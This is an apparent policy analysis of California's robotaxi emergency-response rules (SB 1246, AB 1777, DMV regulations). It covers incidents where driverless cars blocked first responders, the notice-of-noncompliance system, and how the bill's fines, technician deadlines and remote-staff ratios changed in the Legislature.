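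SB 1246 does not apply in Texas, but a case from Austin is useful for comparison because city officials described it publicly. On 1 March 2026, a gunman in the city's nightlife district killed three people and injured 15 before he died. The first 911 call came at 1:58 a.m. About eight minutes later, a Waymo car stopped in the middle of Nueces Street and blocked an ambulance, Commander Roger Patterson of the local emergency medical service told council members, according to The Austin Chronicle. The ambulance took another route.

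Waymo confirmed that the car was on its way to pick up a rider (Axios, *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting*, 2026), so it was empty.

Accounts differ on how the car moved. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that a police officer got in and drove it into a parking garage within 90 seconds of arriving. In the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026), the officer spoke to Waymo through the car's speaker and the car then moved into the garage. The officer could have done both. The street was clear within about two minutes of his arrival, and the emergency medical service said there was no significant effect on patient care.

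The car was probably easier to move because it had a steering wheel, which Zoox vehicles lack. Jay Blazek Crossley, who runs a Texas transport safety group, told the Tribune that four years earlier police had no system for getting into a robotaxi and moving it.

Most press attention went to that one car because a bystander had filmed it. A second obstruction a few minutes later may have been worse. Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances, but four or five Waymo cars stood at Sixth and Guadalupe Streets, and ambulances backed up behind them. Firefighters and police tried to wave the cars on for several minutes, through several cycles of the traffic light. The cars moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote staff. The officials' reassurance about patient care concerned the blockage on Nueces Street, and the Chronicle's account includes no similar statement about this one.

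Police Lieutenant William White said AVs were following traffic signals more than officers' directions. The city expected companies to keep their cars about 1,000 feet away from a major emergency. Patterson said the zone that night was "significantly smaller".

City of Austin's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026) lists White, Patterson and a fire battalion chief as the scheduled speakers for their departments. Waymo did not attend. It told the Chronicle that it had already answered all questions about the event and given a confidential account of it, including lessons learned and planned improvements to its emergency procedures.

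Neither obstruction would have come close to a $10,000 penalty under California's law. The first ambulance found another route, and the second delay seems to have lasted only minutes. SB 1246's requirement to send a technician would have applied, but both cars would probably have been gone before one arrived.

### San Francisco in 2026

San Francisco's fire department was still recording blocked engines in 2026, but no published account from that year appears to give the date, place and duration of a case in which a single robotaxi caused an obstruction at an emergency. In July, department spokesman Mariano Elias said the department had 31 internal reports on autonomous vehicles, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026). He did not say what period the reports covered. Fire crews described about 65 incidents in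 2023, so the 31 must cover a shorter period or a narrower kind of case.

Elias described fire engines ending up "nose to nose" with a Waymo car on a street too narrow to pass. The car detects the siren and stops, which is usually the right response but here blocks the engine. Firefighters can scan a QR code on the car to report the problem, but Elias said this worked only some of the time.

SFMTA told the CPUC that the fire department's normal procedure is for firefighters to walk up to the car and try hand signals first. If those fail, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the remote employee cannot move the car, the company may release control so that a firefighter can drive it. The procedure SFMTA describes does not include asking for a technician. If crews still work this way in July 2028, many obstructions will end without a request that could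 start the 30-minute clock.

Fire officials thought the problem was getting worse again. According to AI Directory's summary of an April 2026 WIRED report, the head of the department said Waymo cars were frequently blocking station exits, and city leaders spoke of "backsliding" after earlier improvements. Waymo replied that it valued feedback from first responders and had trained more than 35,000 of them.

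Federal crash reports record one case more precisely, but they omit what SB 1246 would require a city to prove. A report submitted in June 2026 describes a collision between a stopped, driverless Waymo car and a first responder's vehicle on a San Francisco street at 1:07 a.m. Nobody reported an injury, and the Waymo car needed a tow, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), which reproduces the filing. Platform Aeronaut also lists a San Francisco collision at 8:56 p.m., reported in March, and one at an intersection at 1:21 p.m., in its January entry. In both, the Waymo car had stopped and later needed a tow.

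None of the three entries shows whether the responders were on an emergency call, who asked for help or how long the road stayed blocked. Waiting for a tow could easily take more than half an hour, so one of these cars might have met the test, but the reports lack the detail to confirm it. They do suggest that section 38801 would matter after a crash, since a crash that immobilizes a car triggers the duty to send a technician even if no official asks.

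Companies' new duties toward first responders under state rules began in July 2026. That same week, on the night of 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in traffic after a fireworks show in the Presidio, a large park in San Francisco. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). The station reported no injuries. Without evidence that a car held up emergency or police work, no city could claim the $10,000 penalty, but cars with dead batteries would still have triggered the duty to send technicians. The following week, Moon (2026) reported in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders* that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road safety regulator, had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

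The clearest dated case involving one car occurred on 10 November on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. CHP patrol cars were carrying out a traffic break, driving slowly across the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a Waymo car tailgated them and tried to get past. The headline of *Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) suggests that the car succeeded, but Woodard's summary of the video mentions only an attempt.

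A traffic break is a law enforcement operation, so SB 1246 could in principle cover interference with it. But this car was moving, so no technician was needed to retrieve it. An officer could instead issue a notice of AV noncompliance if the car broke a traffic law. The freeway ban the DMV had imposed on Waymo by 17 November was a much heavier sanction than any fine in the new law.

### How long one car blocks the way

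No public dataset records how long single robotaxis obstruct emergency crews. Waymo reports how long its cars stop to the CPUC, but confidentially. By the April hearing, Austin's public dashboard had logged 248 AV incidents since 2023, but the city does not independently verify the reports, which include collisions and near misses as well as stalled cars.

The closest figure comes from San Francisco's Traffic Management Center, which handles problems that affect the city's transit. Its staff took about 20 minutes on average to resolve a stalled robotaxi, according to data that Fast Company obtained and Futurism's *Beta Tested* (2026) relayed. Robotaxis may delay ambulances and fire engines for less time than they delay buses, because emergency crews can move the cars themselves. Staff are also more likely to log a long stoppage than one that ends in a minute, which would raise the average.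 Even with a 20-minute average, some stops could have lasted more than 30 minutes.

The figures for individual incidents measure different things, so they cannot be combined into a typical delay.

| Incident | Reported time | What the time measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grass fire near Redwood City, August 2025 | About 30 minutes | An officer reaching and moving the car |
| Ambulance in the San Francisco blackout, December 2025 | 40 minutes | The ambulance's late arrival |
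| Nueces Street, Austin, March 2026 | Under 2 minutes | From the officer's arrival until the car moved |
| Sixth and Guadalupe Streets, Austin, March 2026 | Several minutes | Attempts to direct the cars by hand |
| Gas explosion in Dallas, 2026 | Over 3 minutes | The car blocking emergency crews |

The Dallas explosion was fatal, and a remote worker delayed moving the car by asking for an officer's identification. These details come from the OECD's *Waymo Robotaxi Blocks Emergency Crews During Deadly Dallas Explosion* (2026), an AI-generated summary, so they are less reliable than the testimony from Austin.

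The short delays in the table resemble those in San Francisco's 2023 fire reports, where most delays lasted ten minutes or less. If that pattern holds, the $10,000 penalty will not apply to most single-car obstructions. Of the California cases in the table, only the ambulance in the blackout probably meets the penalty's test.

Even a short delay can matter to a patient. At a state Senate hearing on 24 March 2026, Cortese asked how quickly an AV company should respond when firefighters need its help to reach someone trapped in or under a car. Adam Wood, the retired San Francisco firefighter, said crews would need access in less than five minutes, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026). Cortese recalled that ambulances in the San Jose area had about eight and a half minutes to reach a call, and Wood agreed that was roughly right. A two-minute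 obstruction would use up almost a quarter of that time. The 30 minutes in SB 1246 is about three and a half times the time allowed for the ambulance's whole journey.

Senator Kelly Seyarto, who has worked as a senior first responder, thought dispatchers could limit the harm when a robotaxi blocks a crew by sending the next closest crew from another direction. Firefighters can also cut open a car to reach someone inside. He acknowledged that sending another crew could still cause a delay. It also requires another crew to be free, which is less likely during a large emergency.

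The DMV can look into obstructions of any length. Miguel Acosta, who heads its autonomous vehicle branch, told the senators that when a car blocks a fire engine, his staff meet the company, establish the facts and may ask how it will fix the problem. If the company cannot fix it, the department turns to its enforcement powers. This process may prevent further two-minute obstructions, but it sets no fixed penalty for one that has already happened.

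Wood said that AV companies were not alerting dispatchers to stuck cars, and that the crew in the field usually had to make the call. By then, Cortese said, "you're already late." The delay before the call does not count toward the 30 minutes in SB 1246.

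## The 2024 law and the 2026 state regulations

Fire crews that call a robotaxi company about a stuck car have had a legal right to a quick answer only since 1 July 2026. The emergency provisions of Assembly Bill 1777 (AB 1777), a 2024 law, became operative that day, along with DMV rules that carry them out. SB 1246 builds on both.

### From test drivers to empty cars

The Legislature opened public roads to autonomous vehicles in 2012 with SB 1298, by Senator Alex Padilla. The bill let companies test with a driver in the seat, and the DMV wrote the detailed rules in 2014. The DMV's rules for driverless cars took effect on 2 April 2018, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation.

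The 2018 rules dealt with emergencies mostly by requiring companies to give police a plan for interacting with the vehicles and to tell local authorities where and when they would test. The rules also required a link through which remote staff could talk to passengers, but set no deadline for answering a firefighter.

Companies testing automated cars also filed yearly reports on disengagements, times when the automated mode switched off because of a failure or for safety. A car that sat in front of a fire station with its system still running might never appear in those reports.

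### What AB 1777 requires

After San Francisco's public safety officials raised concerns about robotaxis, the Legislature passed AB 1777, by Assemblymember Phil Ting of San Francisco. Newsom signed it in September 2024. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), gave companies until July 2026 to prepare.

A company must run a dedicated telephone line for emergency officials whenever one of its AVs is on a public road, at no cost to public agencies. A person with "situational awareness" of the company's AVs must answer within 30 seconds and be able to immobilize the car, let an official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

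A recorded message or a place in a queue does not meet this standard. San Francisco's dispatchers spent most of their calls to Waymo on hold during the December 2025 blackout, and Waymo's handling of many of those calls would presumably break the law today. But the limit covers only the time to answer, so an operator who picks up after ten seconds and then takes 15 minutes to free the car has met it.

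The DMV's regulation is worded slightly more loosely than the statute. The statute requires awareness of "all autonomous vehicles on public roads", but the California DMV's *Order to Adopt* refers only to "the autonomous vehicle". The difference does not matter when one car is stuck, but in a blackout a dispatcher may need to ask about every car in a district. The statute should prevail, since a regulation cannot relax a statute's requirements.

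Each car must have a two-way voice device that connects a nearby official to a remote operator within 30 seconds. The operator must have the same powers over the car as the person on the telephone line. This lets a firefighter beside the car get help without knowing the company's number.

AB 1777 requires companies to give police and firefighters access to a car's manual override, if it has one, and to train them to use it. The law does not require cars to have an override, so this duty does little to help a crew blocked by a Zoox vehicle. SB 1246 addresses that gap.

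Officials can order a company's vehicles out of an area by sending a geofencing message. They can identify the area by a street address or an intersection and send the message by any commonly available method, so a city does not need special mapping software. The message must include an initial duration, which officials can extend.

Under both the statute and the regulation, the company has two minutes to tell its fleet to detour or leave, so a car hemmed in by fire engines might take much longer to get out without the company missing the limit. The California DMV added in its April announcement that cars inside the zone must exit and no others may enter. Several accounts misdescribe the two-minute limit. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *California's 'robotaxi crackdown'*, for example, reported that the company must make a car detour or leave within that time.

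A city may also have to wait to use the system. After the city notifies a company that it wants to send these messages, the company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. A city that first gave notice on 1 July 2026 could have waited until mid-August.

These duties apply to testing as well as deployment, so they cover Zoox. They do not apply when a human operator is in the vehicle, as in Tesla's Bay Area service. Heavy commercial trucks are exempt from the rules on voice devices and overrides.

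AB 1777 sets no fine for missing any of these deadlines. It relies instead on a compliance certificate that the DMV requires for some permit decisions. The DMV's regulations repeat the emergency duties and go further by letting the department restrict or suspend a permit for any breach of the deployment rules.

### Why a notice of noncompliance carries no fine

Ting originally wanted manufacturers to receive traffic citations for their driverless cars' violations. The May 2024 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 1777* (2024) would have required these citations and given the manufacturer 60 days after the judgment to fix any software error that caused the violation.

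The Judicial Council, which makes policy for California's courts, objected to the bill. Writing for the council, Jasperson (2024) argued in *Assembly Bill 1777 (Ting), as amended August 23, 2024* that traffic penalties are designed for individuals. If a driver ignores a ticket, the state can suspend the driver's license or take money from wages, but these methods do not clearly work against a company. A company might not learn of the citation until the court had added further fines. The council preferred an administrative process at the DMV. It dropped its opposition on 28 August 2024, after amendments took the courts out of the bill.

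These are good reasons to keep companies out of traffic court, but they do not rule out a fine. Under SB 1246, a city has to file an ordinary civil lawsuit and serve the company with the claim, which avoids most of the problem.

The enacted law instead created the notice of AV noncompliance. Press coverage often blurred the difference between this notice and a traffic ticket. KTVU titled its article *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, although the text describes notices to companies. FOX 11 wrote that the law mirrors the consequences for human drivers, but acknowledged that it defines no financial punishment.

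Section 228.42 of the regulations, which governs the notices, sets no fine, assigns no points and specifies no number of notices that triggers a sanction. Elsewhere, the deployment rules require a company to pay the DMV a $3,275 application fee, but they set no fine for breaking a traffic law.

Parking tickets add to the confusion because they do cost money. *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026) reports that Waymo received 8,309 tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and 17 July 2026 and had to pay $957,008, or about $115 each. All were for illegal parking, despite the words "Traffic tickets" in the title.

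| | Notice of AV noncompliance | Parking ticket | SB 1246 penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What leads to it | A peace officer sees an alleged traffic violation | Illegal parking | A long obstruction of emergency work, or a breach of section 38801 |
| Who acts on it | The DMV | The city | A court, after a city or county sues |
| Money | None | A fine for each ticket | Up to $10,000 or $5,000 |
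| Available from | July 2026 | Already in use | July 2028 |

### How a notice works

The officer records the alleged violation, its date, time and place, the license plate, and confirmation that the automated system was engaged. The DMV's announcement refers to moving violations, but the regulation covers any alleged violation of the Vehicle Code or of a local traffic ordinance adopted under it.

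After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or hands it to a company representative who comes to the scene. The officer may also tell the remote operator, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), a memo to manufacturers. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer marks it for priority review because the car endangered someone.

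Under the regulations, both periods start when the company receives the notice. The statute counts from when the officer issues it, but lets the DMV choose a different timeframe. If a notice stays in an empty car until the car returns to its depot, the company and the DMV could disagree about when the period began. A company that forwards a notice late could have its permit restricted or lose it.

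The Assembly Committee on Transportation complained that police do not have to send the DMV copies of notices, which would make it hard to tell whether a company had withheld one. This is correct for traffic stops, but in other cases, such as when an officer sees a violation and does not stop the car, the regulation requires the officer to send copies to both the DMV and the company within 72 hours. The committee also wrote that notices would start on 1 January 2026, but the starting date in the regulation is 1 July.

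Under Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 38752*, a notice does not create a presumption that the vehicle is unsafe, and the company can contest the notice. Neither the statute nor the regulation provides a hearing, so a company would presumably send its objections to the DMV.

A DMV spokesperson told the Miami Herald that the department reviews the incident, investigates if necessary and decides whether the company has to fix anything. It can ask for video, sensor data and details of all similar incidents, so one notice could lead to questions about the company's whole fleet. The DMV can suspend a company's permit for ignoring such a request. KTVU reported that repeated or severe violations could lead to "incremental enforcement actions", up to losing the permit. AB 1777 gives the DMV more information for adjusting permits after repeated problems, according to Land Line's *California governor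 signs into law rule on autonomous vehicle violations* (2024).

For emergency crews, the main advantage of a notice is that the obstruction doesn't have to last a minimum time. If a robotaxi fails to yield to a fire engine for two minutes, a police officer who sees it can issue a notice, but the $10,000 penalty would not apply. Only peace officers can issue notices, so firefighters, who wrote most of the early reports of blocked engines in San Francisco, generally have to rely on an officer being there.

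### Bills that failed

AB 316 would have made a larger change by requiring a human safety operator in heavy AVs. The Senate passed it by 36 votes to 2, but Newsom vetoed it on 22 September 2023, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316*. The DMV's 2026 regulations instead opened California's roads to driverless trucks.

Senator Cortese's SB 915, the 2024 bill on local authorization, also failed, so companies still do not need a city's approval to deploy robotaxis. Before deployment, a company must notify local authorities in writing of the roads it will use, the start date, the days and hours of operation, and a contact person.

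AB 3061, by Assemblymember Matt Haney of San Francisco, would have required companies to report incidents such as collisions and traffic violations to the DMV. The department would have had to remove personal information and trade secrets before releasing the reports, according to the bill's digest on LegiPlex. The Legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. The DMV has since required much more reporting, but its deployment rules do not require publishing what companies submit about stuck cars.

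The last section of SB 1246 mentions another bill, SB 1315. Such references usually coordinate two bills that would amend the same section of a code. It is unclear what SB 1315 would have changed or whether it became law, so anyone relying on the exact wording of the amended sections should check it.

### The April 2026 regulations

The DMV released its first draft of the rules on 30 August 2024, four weeks before Newsom signed AB 1777, and formally proposed them in April 2025. The public could comment on the last changes from 21 January to 5 February 2026, according to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*. The department announced the final rules on 28 April. Some applied immediately, while the emergency duties and the notices applied from July.

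The regulations slow the rollout of new AVs. A company with ordinary cars must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply for deployment. To expand into a new area, it generally needs 25,000 test miles. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicles and operations are safe. According to Inside Global Tech, commenters objected that this requirement went further than industry definitions, but the DMV kept it.

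Companies must now update their interaction plans for first responders every year and include more practical detail, such as how to approach the car safely, tell whether it is in autonomous mode and disconnect its power.

#### Smaller sanctions

An early version of AB 1777 would have let the DMV impose graduated sanctions by limiting a company's area, hours, road types or speed, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *AB 1777*. The enacted law left this out, but the DMV put a similar power into its regulations.

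Under section 228.22, the DMV can cut a company's fleet, area or hours, require a person in the vehicle, or bar the cars from a type of road or from driving in certain weather. It can also impose restrictions that the section doesn't list. The DMV could now order the kind of fleet reduction that it had to negotiate with Cruise, and it could limit the order to one neighborhood.

A restriction has no fixed length. The company can submit data to show that it has dealt with the problem, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. If a restriction takes effect immediately because of an imminent hazard, the company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request. The restriction stays in force in the meantime.

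The section on immediate restrictions covers deployment permits but refers to a hazard from AV "testing", apparently by mistake. A company that carries paying passengers could argue that the power to impose immediate restrictions does not apply to it, but this would probably fail because section 228.24 separately allows them when deployment poses an imminent hazard.

#### Reports of stuck cars

Before 2026, the DMV learned about immobilizations only from social media and news reports, according to the Assembly Committee on Transportation. Companies in deployment must now report them every quarter. A report must include how long the immobilization lasted, any interference with emergency crews, what the company tried before a person drove the car, whether the car stopped on rail tracks, and whether several of the company's vehicles were immobilized at the same time.

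The DMV's definition of an immobilization leaves out many of the stops that cause trouble. A car that blocked an ambulance for 20 minutes and then drove off after advice from a remote assistant would not have to appear in the report. If the December 2025 blackout happened now, the report would have to include at most 63 of Waymo's 1,593 stops.

### The first five months

The most important action since July was the DMV's decision to bar Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The restriction took effect on 11 November 2026, but the department did not announce it until 17 November. It applies to Waymo's driverless testing permit as well as its deployment permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026), so Waymo cannot test driverless cars on the freeways either.

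*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the DMV cited two recent incidents in the Bay Area. In one, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the other, a Waymo car tried to pass officers during the Highway Patrol's traffic break on Interstate 280. The department said Waymo's cars had kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrective actions and restrictions. Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collision.

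The DMV acted within a day of the traffic break on 10 November. The new rules let it bar the service from one type of road while allowing it to keep running on ordinary streets.

The effects soon went beyond California when Waymo paused freeway driving nationwide, affecting five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) notes that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California.

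KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* reported that the restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problems. AB 1777 may give the DMV more leverage. If returning to freeways counts as reinstating a permit or expanding Waymo's operational design domain, the company would first have to certify that it complies with the rules on the hotline, voice devices and overrides.

This was a strong response to moving cars that entered places they should have avoided. It is weaker evidence of how the DMV will treat a stalled car that blocks a fire engine, since no restriction for that reason appears to have become public since July.

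There also seems to be no public count of the notices police have issued. Companies must forward them to the DMV, so it should have nearly all of them. Without a count, the public can't tell whether officers rarely use the notices or the DMV is following up on hundreds of them.

The first immobilization reports cover July to September 2026. They should include any Waymo cars that ran out of power in a traffic lane after the 4 July fireworks in San Francisco and needed towing. The regulation sets the reporting dates on the last day of each quarter, so the first reports may have been due on either 30 September or 31 December.

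Even less is known about whether companies answer calls within 30 seconds. The deployment rules require quarterly reports on immobilizations, system failures and miles driven, but not on how long officials wait on the phone. The DMV can request records of "emergency response interactions" when it investigates an incident. Otherwise, cities must rely on their own dispatch recordings.

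## How the bill changed in the Legislature

SB 1246 began as a minor bill about crash data, with no provisions on blocked fire engines, technicians or fines. As introduced by Senator Dave Cortese on 19 February 2026, it would have required AVs to store at least 45 seconds of sensor data before and after a collision, whenever feasible, instead of 30 seconds before it. It would also have let the DMV hold certain public hearings online as well as in person, according to LegiList's *SB 1246* (2026).

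Cortese replaced the bill's whole text on 24 March. That day he also chaired an informational hearing on AVs as head of the Senate Transportation Committee. *Senator Dave Cortese Puts Autonomous Vehicle Industry on Notice* (2026), from his office, presented the bill as a way to "crack down on regulatory gaps". The March text was much stricter than the law Newsom signed six months later.

### The versions compared

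The March text passed the Senate Transportation Committee by 8 votes to 3 on 7 April and the Senate Judiciary Committee by 9 to 3 on 21 April. Scott Wiener, whose district includes San Francisco, cast one of the no votes in the Judiciary Committee, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 1246* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee passed an amended version by 5 to 2 on 14 May. The full Senate approved the bill by 27 to 9, on 27 May according to CalMatters' page on the bill.

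The biggest changes came in the Assembly. The staff of its Transportation Committee proposed ten amendments for the hearing on 22 June, and Cortese accepted them.

| | March text | May text (passed by the Senate) | June text, before the Assembly's changes | Enacted law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blocking emergency work | $10,000, no minimum time | $10,000, no minimum time | $10,000, no minimum time | Up to $10,000, more than 30 minutes after a request for a technician |
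| Other obstructions | $1,000 after 5 minutes, $5,000 after 30 | Same | $1,000 after 5 minutes, more after 30 | No separate fine |
| Technician's arrival | Within 10 minutes | Within 20 minutes, 90 per cent of the time | Maximum times set by the DMV | DMV guidelines |
| Remote staff per robotaxi | 1 to 3 | 1 to 5 | 1 to 5 | No ratio |
| California license | All remote staff and technicians | Same | Same | Not required, but remote drivers need a license valid in California |
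| Manual controls | Emergency steering wheel | Emergency steering wheel | Override to disable the car or put it in neutral | Remote alternatives for cars without manual controls |

Several official analyses carry the date of an older version of the bill than the one they describe, which makes the changes easy to misdate. The Senate's floor analysis is labeled with the March version but includes the staffing ratio from May. The June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Transportation lists the 18 May version but describes arrival times set by the DMV, which do not appear in the floor analysis of that day. Cortese probably made that change on 15 June, the version date at the top of the next committee's analysis.

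### How the fine narrowed

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the March version of the bill would have fined a company $1,000 for a drivable robotaxi that caused an obstruction for more than five minutes, $5,000 for one that did so for more than 30 minutes, and $10,000 for one that interfered with emergency or police work. The two smaller fines covered traffic lanes, crosswalks, intersections, bus and bicycle lanes, fire hydrants and several other places. The fines would have applied even if nobody had asked for a technician.

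The later changes removed fines that could have applied to two earlier incidents. On 7 June 2023, a Waymo car blocked a San Francisco fire station for more than eight minutes as an engine tried to leave for a medical call. The March text would probably have cost the company $10,000, but the obstruction is too short for a fine under the enacted law. During the December 2025 blackout, a Waymo car delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes. The March text would have allowed a $5,000 fine if the car was in the way for all of that time. The enacted law has no fine for that kind of delay, although a company that failed to send a technician could still owe up to $5,000.

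The Assembly committee's staff objected most strongly to the smallest fine. They thought it was unrealistic in any urban area to fine a company $1,000 because a technician hadn't reached a stalled car within five minutes. But the five-minute limit applied only to "drivable" cars, and companies had 30 minutes if a car needed field staff or towing. The staff were right if "drivable" included any car that a person could get into and drive away, but if it meant a car that could continue after remote advice, nobody had to reach the car within five minutes. The committee removed the fine, although clearer wording would have solved the problem.

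The June analysis lists the middle fine as "$30,00", which cannot mean $30,000 because the same document gives $10,000 as the highest penalty for an obstruction.

#### Where the 30-minute clock came from

The staff accepted that AVs blocking an active emergency were a legitimate concern, and they kept the $10,000 fine for those cases. Under their eighth amendment, the fine would apply only if the obstruction lasted more than half an hour after an official had asked for a technician. The enacted law uses this test with small changes of wording.

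The analysis gives no reason for choosing 30 minutes. The bill already had a 30-minute limit for removing a car that needed field staff or a tow truck, so the staff seem to have moved that limit from ordinary obstructions to emergencies. They also changed its starting point from the detection of the obstruction to an official's request, which may come much later or not at all.

The 30-minute limit makes more sense as an estimate of how long a company reasonably needs to send someone through traffic than as a measure of medical need. Adam Wood, a retired firefighter, had told senators in March that crews needed access to a trapped person in less than five minutes.

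When Cortese accepted the new test, he told the committee that companies would face penalties if an AV interfered with first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Transportation* (2026). He did not mention that the time counts only if a technician has been requested.

#### Who could impose it

Under the March text, a city or county would have imposed the fines, but it was unclear how. In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff warned that courts would probably not let cities handle the fines like parking tickets. To address this, the Assembly Judiciary Committee asked in June for wording under which a city attorney or county counsel would seek the fines in court.

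Under the requested wording, the attorney would still "impose" the penalty, although the same passage referred to a court action. The enacted law leaves the decision to impose a penalty to the court. The amounts also changed from fixed sums in the April list to maximums. By 1 July, the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance was describing penalties of "up to" $5,000 or $10,000.

The $5,000 fine also came to cover fewer violations. In March it applied to any breach of a company's permit or the regulations behind it, and to breaches of the bill's rules on remote staff. The July text would still have let city attorneys and county counsels sue over permit violations. Sarah Boot, speaking for the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association, had objected on 22 June that the DMV had the expertise to judge whether a company was complying with its permit. The enacted law limits the fine to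 breaches of section 38801.

Boot's argument is convincing for technical matters, such as the design of an automated system, but weaker for rules about answering emergency calls, because a city's dispatchers know better than the DMV how long they waited on hold.

Lawmakers also dropped a useful definition from the July text, which described a "commercial autonomous vehicle" as one operated without a human driver for compensation "or as part of a commercial enterprise". That definition would almost certainly have covered Zoox's free rides in San Francisco. The enacted law instead refers to an AV that "operates as a commercial vehicle", so a company that does not charge for rides can more easily argue that the larger fine does not apply.

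### How quickly a technician must arrive

The March version of the bill required a technician to reach the scene within ten minutes of a crash or a first responder's request. Opponents told the Senate Judiciary Committee that this was impossible in much of California and that a company might need more than an hour to reach a vehicle on some highways. *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), a comment that the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation sent to Cortese on 17 April, also criticized the deadline for ignoring geography and traffic.

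The opponents claimed that parts of California's highways had more than 60 miles between exits, and a footnote cited exits 50 and 78 on Interstate 40. California numbers its exits by mileage, so those two should be only about 28 miles apart. Even so, a technician would have to drive almost 170 miles an hour to cover that distance in ten minutes.

They also argued that a technician should not have to arrive in less time than the average Los Angeles commute of nearly 32 minutes. This comparison is poor because commuters travel between a fixed home and workplace, whereas a company can place technicians around the city, near the streets its cars use most.

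A ten-minute limit would still have been hard to meet in San Francisco. In 2023, Waymo told the CPUC that its retrievals took about ten minutes on average, and Cruise reported about 14. If those averages were typical of individual retrievals, both companies would have missed the limit regularly.

Cortese relaxed the rule in May. Under his amendments, listed in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026), a company had to dispatch a technician immediately and get one to the scene within 20 minutes at least 90 per cent of the time. Allowing some late arrivals answered part of the objection, but the rule would still have been a problem for driverless trucks, which may spend most of their time on remote highways.

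A percentage target is also harder for a city to enforce. One late technician wouldn't prove a violation, so the city would need records of all the company's call-outs. A company could meet the target on ordinary days but miss it on the night of a blackout, when many crews need help at once.

The June version no longer contained the 20-minute target. It required the DMV to set maximum arrival times by 1 January 2028, and a company that exceeded them could have been fined $5,000. The Assembly committee's staff thought traffic was too unpredictable for any fixed limit and proposed guidelines with "reasonable" response times instead. The enacted law adopts that approach and gives the DMV six more months.

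The Legislature had little evidence for any of these numbers. The Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis from April, says that little information was available on Waymo's technicians, including how many there were, how quickly they arrived and whether Waymo employed them directly. Without that information, lawmakers could not know whether a limit of ten or 20 minutes would require a few more staff or a different kind of operation. This was a good reason to collect response times before setting a limit, and the enacted law requires companies to report them. However, the Legislature could have set a provisional limit for dense cities, where the strongest objections about distance do not apply.

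### How many cars one person can supervise

In March, Cortese proposed requiring at least one remote assistant or remote driver for every three robotaxis. The May version required one for every five. Waymo had roughly one for every 40, and had reported about 70 on duty at any given time for all its cities. The company has more than 2,100 cars in the San Francisco area and Los Angeles. If all of them were carrying passengers at once, the March ratio would require at least 700 people on duty, and the May ratio at least 420.

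Cortese argued that remote staff were each responsible for dozens of vehicles, and that first responders could not wait for a company with too few people. The blackout supports his argument, because Waymo had as many as 829 cars in the outage area that day and its staff could not keep up with the cars' requests. At a ratio of one person for every five cars, Waymo would have needed up to 166 people for those cars alone.

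The case for a fixed ratio is much weaker on an ordinary day. From July to September 2026, remote staff helped Waymo's California cars about 73 times an hour, according to state data Hubbard analyzed. Seventy people could probably handle that many requests if most were brief, even with other states to cover. The Reason Foundation objected that the ratio was not tied to how often cars need help per hour, trip or mile. A company whose cars rarely need help would have to hire as many people per car as one whose cars need it constantly.

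#### The Bogg and Birrell study

The main research in the debate was *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, a study by Bogg and Birrell. They ran experiments on how well people monitored simulated AVs as the number of vehicles changed. They tested monitoring separately from intervening or driving remotely.

According to the Assembly Committee on Transportation's summary, one person could best supervise five to seven vehicles. Supervisors' awareness of the situation and the quality of their decisions peaked at five. They could handle temporary surges of up to nine before their performance fell significantly or they began to miss vehicles that needed help.

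People who watched only three vehicles also had trouble, tending to mistake normal driving for a problem and take over when they did not need to. This counted against Cortese's original ratio. The May amendments changed the ratio to 1 to 5, where the study found the best performance, although the committee's list of changes gives no reason for the new number.

The study is a poor guide to how many assistants Waymo needs. Waymo says its assistants do not watch cars continuously and respond only when a car sends a request for advice. A person who answers one request at a time can serve many more cars than a person who has to notice problems on several screens. The number of assistants needed therefore depends more on the number of requests and how long each one takes than on the number of cars.

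The right number of cars per assistant could also be lower than five in an emergency. The experiments left out direct intervention, so they do not show what happens when an assistant spends ten minutes talking to a fire captain about one blocked street and can do little for other cars.

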